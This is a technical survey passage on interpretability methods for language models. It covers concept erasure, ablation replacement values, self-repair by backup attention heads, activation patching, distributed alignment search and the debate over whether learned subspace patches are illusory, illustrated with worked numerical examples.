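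Even a perfect linear erasure can leave the variable usable. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in reality states, while in belief states it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, so the theorem applies and an ordinary logistic probe does no better than chance. But a threshold at 0.5 identifies the condition with 87.5% accuracy when the two are equally common, and neurons in a network routinely compute thresholds. In practice, a lot of information can remain after erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy on gender in word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network trained on the resulting vectors still reached 85.0%.

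There is no known general method for erasing a variable from all nonlinear readers. Jiang notes that erasure designed against one nonlinear classifier has failed to protect against another, and *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a variable from every nonlinear reader without badly damaging the state is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Refitting a nonlinear probe after erasure is therefore a useful check, but if the probe fails, that shows only that this particular probe could not find the variable.

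### What else the edit removes

Ablation always replaces the old value with another, and a bad replacement does damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of the replacement "spoofing". A replacement can make the network treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the rest of the state in a way that never occurred in training.

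The usual substitutes differ in how much spoofing they risk. Zero may lie far from anything the network produces. The mean is closer, but may still be a value that no real input gives. Resampling takes the value from a random other input, so the value is realistic but carries specific and usually wrong information. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the single constant that hurts the model least on average:

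a* = the value a that minimises the expected loss of the ablated model

Replacing the activation in a subspace with any constant removes all information about the input from that subspace. So if replacing it with zero does more damage than replacing it with a*, the extra damage must come from the choice of zero.

Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from the older methods comes from the replacement values they insert rather than from the loss of information.

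Optimal ablation is biased when the test set is unbalanced. If nine in ten questions are about reality, the best constant for a belief–reality subspace is probably the one that represents "reality", and the model will still answer most questions correctly. The test would understate how much the model depends on the distinction, so each condition needs its own score.

A subspace that separates two conditions needs particular care with zero. Suppose the coordinate along it is 10.5 in belief states and 9.5 in reality states. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement value v on one scale:

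λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the two conditions' values and Δ is the other condition's value minus the run's own. A dose of 1 leaves the run alone, 0 is neutral, and −1 gives it the other condition's value. In a belief run, the midpoint 10 is neutral, but zero ablation is a dose of 2 × 10/(−1) = −20. In a reality run it is a dose of +20. Zero makes both runs look like extreme cases of reality, and if the model then answers every question with the real colour, that may be why.

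A matched random control tests whether deleting any k directions would have hurt performance as much. *Amnesic Probing* removed as many random directions as INLP had removed, and this comparison strongly affects the interpretation of its results. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent when the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words, no edit | Words, random removal | Words, property erased |
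|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Erasing dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role, lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points. Removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it by 82, which is unsurprising because only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions remained. *Amnesic Probing* counts dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but only the five-point difference is evidence specific to those labels. The evidence for coarse part of speech is much stronger, because erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random removal. A probe could identify the start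 of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy.

A random control subspace can remove much less of a signal than the tested subspace, even when their ranks are equal. A random subspace of rank k in a d-dimensional space holds, on average, only k/d of the squared length of any given direction. If Jiang's Parity models keep the parity along one direction, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 shrinks that signal to roughly 47% of its length, while deleting the parity direction itself reduces it to zero. A model that needs only the sign of the signal can easily still work after the random deletion, which may be why the random control had so little effect on Parity. The control rules out damage from lost rank, but not the possibility that the erased subspace held other useful variables, because deleting a random subspace would only have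 weakened those too.

*Amnesic Probing* has a second control, which tests whether the erasure removed more than the target property. The researchers gave the erased property back as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so the dependency erasure had also removed other information. The same treatment improved the unedited model by three or four points, which complicates the comparison slightly.

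Specificity tests check whether removing a subspace also impairs unrelated behaviours. Many computations may pass through the same part of a network, and removing that part would break most behaviours, including the target one. *Criterion I3 — Specificity*, a page of guidance on validating mechanistic claims, recommends applying the same ablation at the same strength to an unrelated task. In the cup example, the model could be asked which room the cup is in, or the colour of a second object that nobody in the story has a belief about. If the ablation makes those answers wrong too, the subspace holds more than the distinction between belief and reality.

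### Compensation by the rest of the network

Removing a component often harms a network's performance less than expected. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so might have trained a network to compensate for missing ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation, or self-repair, across model families and sizes when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary training text. The self-repair was imperfect and noisy. It rarely offset the ablation's effect exactly, and on some prompts it overcompensated.

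In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that backup heads can make a necessity test badly understate the importance of the heads removed. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads write the correct name in the IOI task. Removing all three lowered the model's margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight previously identified backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads but froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

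Ablating the backups one at a time in the intact model would not reveal them either. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any measurement that treats components one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at recovering the eight known backups, where 0.5 is a random ordering and 1 is perfect. The best ranking from the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve further tests, the ranking agreed with measured repair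 in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that a backup switches on. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the logit difference, and a later neuron always subtracts 60% of whatever the first one adds. The net effect is 4. Deleting the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 4, and an experimenter who expected it to fall by 10 would interpret the other 6 as repair. To distinguish this from a true backup, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. A backup that activates only after a failure should stay flat and then rise, while a neuron that always subtracts a fixed share should respond linearly.

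Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the neurons that carried about half of the True/False verdict in four language models. In 68 the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted two held-out doses with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. However, the held-out doses lie within the range of the fitted ones, and they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. Seven of the ten reachable heads in the IOI circuit also followed the rule. The backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so calling them "dormant" as a group is an overstatement.

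This disagreement affects how to interpret a behaviour that survives removal. A small drop accurately measures the variable's net effect on the output if an opposing component has merely weakened, but it hides the intact network's reliance on the variable if a backup has taken over. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports results that allow for both explanations. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, components outside the group known to suppress repeated tokens supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Repair also occurred in a Pythia model when the heads stayed active and only lost numerical precision, so it does not depend on deletion.

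Most of this research removes heads, neurons or whole layers. When a subspace of the residual stream is removed instead, later layers can also recompute the variable from other token positions or from nonlinear traces. *Amnesic Probing* erased coarse part of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers and found that probes on later layers could read it with an accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

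*LEACE* handles recomputation by erasing at every layer, fitting each eraser to states that earlier erasures have already changed. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, removing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older eraser that also equalises the class means raised it to 3.24, so damage to other information can grow quickly when an edit is applied at every layer. Freezing later components, as Gong and colleagues did, is gentler, but a frozen head keeps the output it computed from the intact state, and that output may contain the variable the experimenter wanted to remove.

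### Removing a distinguishing subspace

To remove the difference between belief and reality, the eraser has to compare states with the same colour. The network described earlier adds a faint copy of the colour on a second coordinate only in reality runs. Its two conditions have the same mean state, so LEACE has nothing to erase, even though the reality answer depends entirely on that copy. Among the "blue" states alone, the difference between the conditions is obvious. Ravfogel and colleagues met the same problem with gender, which can be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but readable among the nurses. They solved it by training each round's classifier within one profession, and training within one colour would work here too.

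Suppose the removal merges the two conditions, so that the model gives the same answer to both questions. Part of this result is guaranteed, because if the subspace P contains every difference between a belief state and a reality state, then (I − P)h is the same for both, and later layers cannot respond differently unless they get the condition from somewhere else. Merging therefore shows that the edited layer and positions were the only effective source of the distinction, but not that the two conditions store the colour in the same format.

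The answers themselves are more informative. If the model now reports the cup's real colour whichever question it gets, the colour has survived but the model can no longer choose between two colours, which is consistent with a switch between stored values. If it favours no colour, the ablation has probably damaged the colour information itself. Texts in which Anna is right about the cup help to distinguish these cases, because a model without a working switch should still answer them correctly. If the model fails in only one condition, as the faint-copy network does in the reality condition when the second coordinate is removed, the two conditions probably depend on different stores of colour.

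If removing the subspace does not change the model's answers, the subspace may only reflect the prompt's wording, but the experimenter should first rule out several other explanations. Refitting a linear and a nonlinear probe within each colour at the edited layer tests whether the distinction between belief and reality survived the edit, and refitting them at later layers tests whether the network has recovered it. The network may recover it from the question itself, since its words indicate whether it is about Anna's belief or the cup, and later attention heads can use them. Ablating at all positions and at successive layers prevents most of this recovery. If the model still distinguishes belief from reality when no probe can, it is reasonable to conclude that its answers do not need the part of the distinction that the probes could detect.

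## Sufficiency: what copying a subspace establishes

Ablation can show that a model relied on something in a subspace. Patching tests whether copying the activations in that subspace from one run into another can also produce a behaviour that the second run lacked.

### Matched inputs and two scores

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a donor text and a receiver text that differ only in the variable of interest.
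2. Patch the subspace from the donor run into the receiver run.
3. Measure how far the output moved from the receiver's answer towards the donor's.

The matching matters because a patch transfers every difference inside the subspace, intended or not. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) presents a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks built from such pairs. In one task, the receiver is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the donor is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Each task has 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs generated from templates, with no sentence in both sets. Every pair also appears with donor and receiver swapped.

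Let z be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the receiver's answer. The total effect is the change in z when the whole input changes:

T = z(donor run) − z(receiver run)

The share of the total effect that a patch recovers is

(z(patched run) − z(receiver run)) / T

If z is −4 in the receiver run and 4 in the donor run, then T is 8, and a patched run with z = 2 has recovered 6/8, or 75%, of T. CausalGym's score, the log odds ratio, is the numerator of this fraction. The share can exceed 100%.

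The other common score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It requires a hypothesis about the network's computation, written as a small algorithm with named variables. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and IIA is the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for each pair.

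In one example, the receiver is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the donor is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Each has one matching pair, so the answer to both is False. Copying the donor's second variable into the receiver makes both pairs count as matching, and the algorithm returns True. The network passes only if it also returns True after the patch, which is unlikely to happen by accident because neither original run gave that answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm, but experiments test only a sample of those interventions.

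IIA doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the example with T = 8, a patched z of 2 and a patched z of 20 both count as successes, while −0.1 counts as a failure even though the patch recovered almost half of the total effect. The score also depends on the hypothesis being tested. If the donor's cup has different colours, the hypothesis that the subspace is a switch and the hypothesis that it prepares the output predict different answers, so the same patched run can count as a success under one and a failure under the other.

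### Copying the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares every subspace patch with whole-state patching at the same layer and positions. Whole-state patching copies everything the donor run computed there and involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there.

At some sites, the effect of patching the full state is known in advance. If the patch covers every position of a layer and the two texts line up token by token, all later computation starts from the donor's states, so the output is the donor's output and the patch recovers exactly 100% of T. The same holds for the final state, the last layer's output at the last position, because the model computes its logits from that state alone.

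A patch at one position usually recovers less of T, because later layers still read the other positions. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, "sweet" and "cherished" in a film review become "vile" and "hated". Patching either word alone at layer 2 of a small Qwen model moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. A mixture of two runs can also push the output further than either text does. In Pythia-410M, copying the whole state at both words at layer 15 recovered 121.7% of T. At such a site, the right reference is the measured effect of whole-state patching, not T.

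Whole-state patching is a meaningful reference only if the donor's own answer is the one the patch should produce. It is unlikely to do well on RAVEL, a benchmark in which a patch should change one attribute of an entity and preserve the others, because it changes all the attributes at once. Similarly, in the cup example, a donor with different colours helps to identify a switch, but copying its whole state also copies its colours. For judging the size of a belief–reality effect, the donor should contain the same two colours as the receiver.

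### Learning the subspace

A patch on single neurons can fail simply because the variable lies along a mixture of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a two-neuron network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its state is

x₁(0.94, 0.34) + x₂(−0.34, 0.94)

which is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. Let the receiver be (0, 1), with state (−0.34, 0.94), and the donor (1, 1), with state (0.60, 1.28). Copying x₁ from the donor should give True.

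Copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the network outputs False. Copying along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the network outputs True. The network computes with x₁ as a separate quantity, but only a patch in the rotated coordinates shows this.

The same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the rotation by training. An orthogonal matrix R rotates the state, the donor's first k rotated coordinates replace the receiver's, and the inverse of R rotates the result back. This is the subspace patch already described, with the columns of U learned. The network's own weights stay fixed. In CausalGym, where k = 1, training minimises the cross-entropy

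−Σ log p(donor's answer in the patched run)

over the training pairs, and the experimenter then scores the learned direction on the test pairs. In standard DAS the experimenter has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a learned mask over the rotated coordinates.

DAS reached an IIA of 100% on a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. It also reached 100% on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, where the hypothesised variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger, Wu and colleagues were then able to split the subspace for this variable into representations of the two words. The perfect score therefore did not show whether the model stored the relation or only the words needed to work it out.

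Researchers fit a difference of means or a probe to the states alone, but they fit DAS to the result of the patch, which gives it a large advantage when that result is also the score. In Pythia-1B, patching along the DAS direction moved the log odds by an average of 10.74 across CausalGym's tasks, compared with 3.66 for a probe, 3.17 for a difference of means and 0.03 for a random direction.

Arora and colleagues checked how much of this lead came from the method's flexibility. They replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", trained again, and subtracted the new score from the original. DAS's adjusted score was 3.34, below the probe's 4.24 and close to the 3.09 for difference of means. They conclude that access to the model's outputs during training accounts for much of DAS's advantage. DAS even found effects in a model with random initial weights, which had learned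 no grammar.

### A part that does more than the whole

Published scores for patching a subspace often exceed the score for whole-state patching, even though whole-state patching copies every direction at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss a one-dimensional DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B, which Tigges and colleagues published in 2024. Patching this direction at every position of a layer scored 109.8%, while whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. On CausalGym, the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score is between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size.

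The sentiment result is the weaker of the two. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated it with the original code and three random initialisations, the average was 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0% to 137.4%. Of the seven models they tried, only Pythia-410M, at 198.8%, showed much sign of a real excess over 100%, and even its band included 100% after a correction for the small number of prompts.

The CausalGym gap remains after correcting an error in the released code. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code had swapped the donor's and receiver's token positions, which mattered on 19 of the 29 tasks. With the positions corrected, the difference of means and the probes rose to nearly the whole-state score on those tasks in five Pythia models, while retrained DAS remained at a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times that score.

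Some of the largest gaps between DAS and whole-state patching occur on tasks the model can hardly do. In one CausalGym task, the model must continue a sentence beginning with "No consultant" with "ever" and one beginning with "The consultant" with "never". Pythia-14M got 38% right, which is worse than guessing (50%). Patching the whole state moved its log odds by 0.10, while patching the direction DAS found moved them by 5.50. An effect that large seems unlikely to come from a grammatical distinction the model barely makes.

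### The first-order account

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the excess with a short calculation. Let D be the donor's state minus the receiver's, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit of movement along each coordinate. To first order, an edit v changes z by w·v. Whole-state patching moves the state by D, so its effect is w·D. Patching along a unit direction u moves the state by (u·D)u, so its effect is

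(w·u)(u·D)

Now take a full set of directions u₁, u₂, … at right angles to each other. Their separate effects add up to

Σ (w·uⱼ)(uⱼ·D) = w·D

because a dot product is the same in any rotated coordinates. One direction therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

That negative remainder can arise without a second feature that opposes the first, so it does not establish that DAS has isolated the variable from interference. Tanyel and Ayvaz show this with a two-dimensional example in which D = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1).

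| What the patch copies | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the state change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the gradient, (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between them, (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| Direction at right angles to the halfway one, (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The donor and receiver differ only in the first coordinate. Copying the halfway direction transfers 0.85 of that difference and also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the two runs agree. Since z rises with both coordinates, the total effect on z is 1.207. The remaining direction has a negative effect only because it reverses the shift in the second coordinate. The direction that isolates the variable is (1, 0), and its effect is 1.

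For any single pair, the largest effect of one direction is ½(w·D + ‖w‖‖D‖), and the direction halfway between w and D achieves it. If θ is the angle between them and is less than 90 degrees, the largest effect relative to whole-state patching is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. It is 1 at zero degrees, so in the earlier example, where the tag and the output weight of 20 lay along the same direction t, no patch along one direction could have a larger effect than the whole patch.

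The formula gives the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where a learned direction falls in that range. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 in the donor run. A patch that reproduces this probability has a cross-entropy of 0.105, while one that raises it to 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.010. Training therefore favours the patch that overshoots the donor. A difference-of-means direction is computed without this loss. If all pairs contrast the same two answers and differ along one direction, patching the difference of means has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state.

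A learned direction can also recover less than T, because the same direction has to work for every pair. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the indirect-object task with twenty names, single DAS directions recovered only about 0.15 to 0.23 of T. Subspaces of rank 16 recovered 1.13 to 1.60 times T, so a low score at rank one does not rule out recovering more than T at a higher rank.

### Changing only the objective

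To test this account, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks in fourteen language models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, sentiment, factual recall and indirect objects. In total, 1,168 model-task combinations met the study's criteria. Tanyel and Ayvaz began with the final state, where whole-state patching gives exactly T, and changed the objective but kept the same starting directions.

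With cross-entropy, DAS found directions whose effect exceeded T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With a squared error that penalised any distance from each pair's total effect, the typical direction's effect was 3.0% away from T. A third objective, which matches the donor's whole distribution over next words, gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times T.

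The geometry also predicted the size of the excess. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average state change was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T. The angle, computed before any training, predicted the largest effect a search could find with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. This range excludes Gemma-2, which caps its logits and fits the approximation less well.

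Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether a second feature makes whole-state patching less effective. CausalGym's agreement pairs can change the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". When only the number changed, the median excess was 1.20–2.14 times T, close to the original 1.17–2.09. Changing only the noun had no effect on the answer on average. These results rule out the noun as the explanation, but the pairs cannot separate grammatical number from other properties of the plural form.

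Scoring on held-out pairs does not remove the excess either, because overshooting improves the score just as much on new sentences. On unseen templates for the indirect-object task with two names, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in all 13 cases. Held-out scoring does detect a direction that fits peculiarities of the training sentences.

IIA can be inflated in the same way. At the final state, the accuracy of whole-state patching equals the model's own accuracy on the donor texts, which had a median between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the model. DAS with cross-entropy reached 0.96 to 1.00. In about half of the cases with an excess, its accuracy was significantly higher than the model's own. In another 317 cases, both methods got every pair right, so IIA could not distinguish them.

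Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped sites inside the network for 78 of the tasks in the six smallest models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At many of these, copying the whole state had no significant effect, which raises the separate problem of patches that act through routes the network does not normally use. Training towards T did not help here, because a single site often carries only a fraction of T. Training towards the whole-state effect at the same site brought the learned effect close to that value. This shows that the size of a learned effect follows its training target, so it is not an independent measurement of the network. For the same reason, the close match does not prove that the learned directions are the right ones.

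### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever someone reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Use the larger of two values: the effect of the site alone, or what it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose.
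3. If the learned effect is reliably above zero but the reference is not, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also repeat the learned patch with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the unpatched run, which shows how much of the effect depends on changing where the model attends. The table gives their results for the film review in the small Qwen model, with effects expressed as multiples of T.

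| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Relative to the whole-state reference, "sweet" at layer 8 seems to matter more than "cherished" at layer 10, although the learned effects alone give the opposite order. Holding attention fixed almost eliminates the excess at "cherished". It does not change the excess at the final state, which comes from the geometry alone.

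The reference copies the state only at the last token of each phrase and combines at most two phrases, so it misses effects that the network spreads more widely. The first-order formula is also only approximate inside the network, where DAS exceeded the maximum the formula predicts at 4,894 sites, mostly by changing attention. The check does not depend on the formula, because it compares two measured effects.

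### Reading the effect of a distinguishing subspace

Suppose DAS finds a direction that turns belief answers into reality answers and recovers 250% of the total effect. The experiment shows that later layers respond strongly to this edit, but not that the direction captures the difference between belief and reality better than one that recovers 100%. The excess may come from movement along directions in which the belief and reality states do not differ.

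More than one direction can match the effect of whole-state patching, so a match does not identify the direction either. In the two-dimensional example, the directions of the state change and the gradient both give an effect of exactly 1. At the final state of real models, these two directions are typically about 80 degrees apart and still have nearly the same effect. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error therefore removes the inflation, but many different directions would satisfy the new objective.

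Learned subspaces from two conditions can look similar only because both conditions were scored on the same output, so their similarity doesn't establish that the conditions share a format. Suppose a change of colour moves the state along one direction in belief runs and along a perpendicular direction in reality runs, and that both directions are at 80 degrees to the same output gradient. In each condition, the learned direction is the one with the largest effect, which lies halfway between the state change and the gradient. The two learned directions then have a cosine of 0.57, even though the colour changes have a cosine of 0.

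One remedy is to search only directions in which the donor and receiver states differ. If every pair differs along a single vector, patching along that vector is identical to whole-state patching, whatever the objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz also calculate the effect of a looser restriction, to eight dimensions out of 2,048 (the state change and seven random directions). At an angle of 80 degrees, the largest possible effect falls from 3.38 times the whole-state effect to about 1.03. A simpler check is to compare the learned belief–reality direction with a difference of means computed within each colour. If the learned direction has a much larger effect, the experimenter should find out what else the patch has moved.

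## Whether a successful patch uses the network's own pathway

A patch can change the output as predicted and still work through a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called the result an interpretability illusion. Several researchers who developed DAS replied two months later that it was not an illusion. The dispute is partly about arithmetic and partly about what one can infer from a successful patch.

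### Disconnected and dormant directions

A direction is causally disconnected if changing the state's coordinate along it never changes the output. A direction is dormant if patching it between real inputs changes almost nothing, although some other value would change the output substantially. Patching either kind of direction alone has little or no effect, but patching along a mixture of the two can have a large effect.

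Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input, a number x, to its output y. It has three hidden units, with input weights (1, 0, 1) and output weights (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

Unit 1 varies with the input but has an output weight of 0, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant. Unit 3 carries x to the output.

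Now patch from a donor with input x′ into a receiver with input x, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The receiver's coordinate along v is x/√2, and the donor's is x′/√2.
2. The patch moves the receiver by the difference times v, which is ((x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, 0).
3. The patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).
4. The output is 0 · (x + x′)/2 + 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

If x is 1 and x′ is 5, the patched state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Unit 3, which normally determines the output, still holds 1. The other 4 comes from unit 2, which is 0 for every real input. The effect is strongest when the patch mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally. At an angle α from the disconnected direction, the patch moves the dormant coordinate by cos α sin α times the difference between the runs, and this product is largest at 45 degrees.

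Suppose units 1 and 2 make up an MLP layer and unit 3 is the residual stream that bypasses it. Patching the whole MLP layer gives the state (x′, 0, x) and leaves the output at x. Patching just one direction inside the layer, however, changes the output completely.

### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether to avoid the first or the second name. Name-mover heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and the earlier research found no significant contribution from it.

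A typical receiver is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The donor reverses the names in the first sentence, but "Mary" is the right answer in both. Copying only the position signal should make the network rule out the name in the wrong position and output "John". The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names, objects and places, and on an unseen template.

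The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, which its output matrix maps to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions lie in the matrix's null space and are causally disconnected from the MLP's output. Any direction splits into a part in the null space and an orthogonal part in the row space. The table gives the average percentage reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. The figures in brackets are the share of answers that changed to the repeated name. A reduction of 100% means the patch brought the difference to zero.

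| What the patch copies | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its null-space part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Copying the MLP's whole activation slightly raised the model's margin for the right name, while copying only the learned direction cut it by almost half. Removing the direction's disconnected, null-space part eliminated most of that effect. The null-space and row-space parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts.

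The problem persisted with a larger subspace. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace that DAS found in the MLP cut the margin by 62%. The researchers then split each of its basis vectors into null-space and row-space parts. Patching the subspace spanned by all 200 resulting directions cut the margin by only 17%, even though it contains the original subspace.

In the most damaging control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction in the random layer, and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This cut the margin more than the original direction had, so a layer can produce such an effect without having learned anything about the task. They expect such directions to exist in any MLP layer between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

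They accept the residual-stream direction as faithful. After layer 8, no direction is invisible to every later component, so they defined the null space as the directions that three name-mover heads cannot read. Removing the part of the direction in this null space reduced the patching effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among attention heads, only those known to write the position signal had outputs that differed along the direction between the two name orders. This evidence supports the direction's faithfulness better than the patching score does, because it follows the signal from the heads that write it to the heads that read it.

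Tanyel and Ayvaz note that this direction, too, has a larger effect than whole-state patching, but on their first-order account, this can happen without a dormant pathway.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the null-space test also rejects good explanations. They apply it to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone accepts as the carrier of x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second vector alone retains only 20% of the effect, so with x = 1 and x′ = 5 the output is 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the accepted direction looks illusory.

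The 20% figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect an even larger loss if it is rescaled to length one, as in the original experiments. In fact, rescaling restores the full effect, both here and for the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, the disputed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the accepted one. So the test doesn't single out the disputed direction either way, which supports the reply's broader point. The small network has only one output, so its row space is a single line. The test can be more informative in GPT-2's MLP, whose row space has 768 dimensions.

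Wu and colleagues also explain why a good direction will often overlap the null space. A network's inputs produce only some of the possible states, and there is no reason to expect the variation among those states to exclude directions that later weights map to zero. An interchange between real inputs will copy some of that variation. They regard this overlap as a fact about the geometry of representations.

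They also dispute the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of the task right, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that the percentage drop in the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. For example, a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

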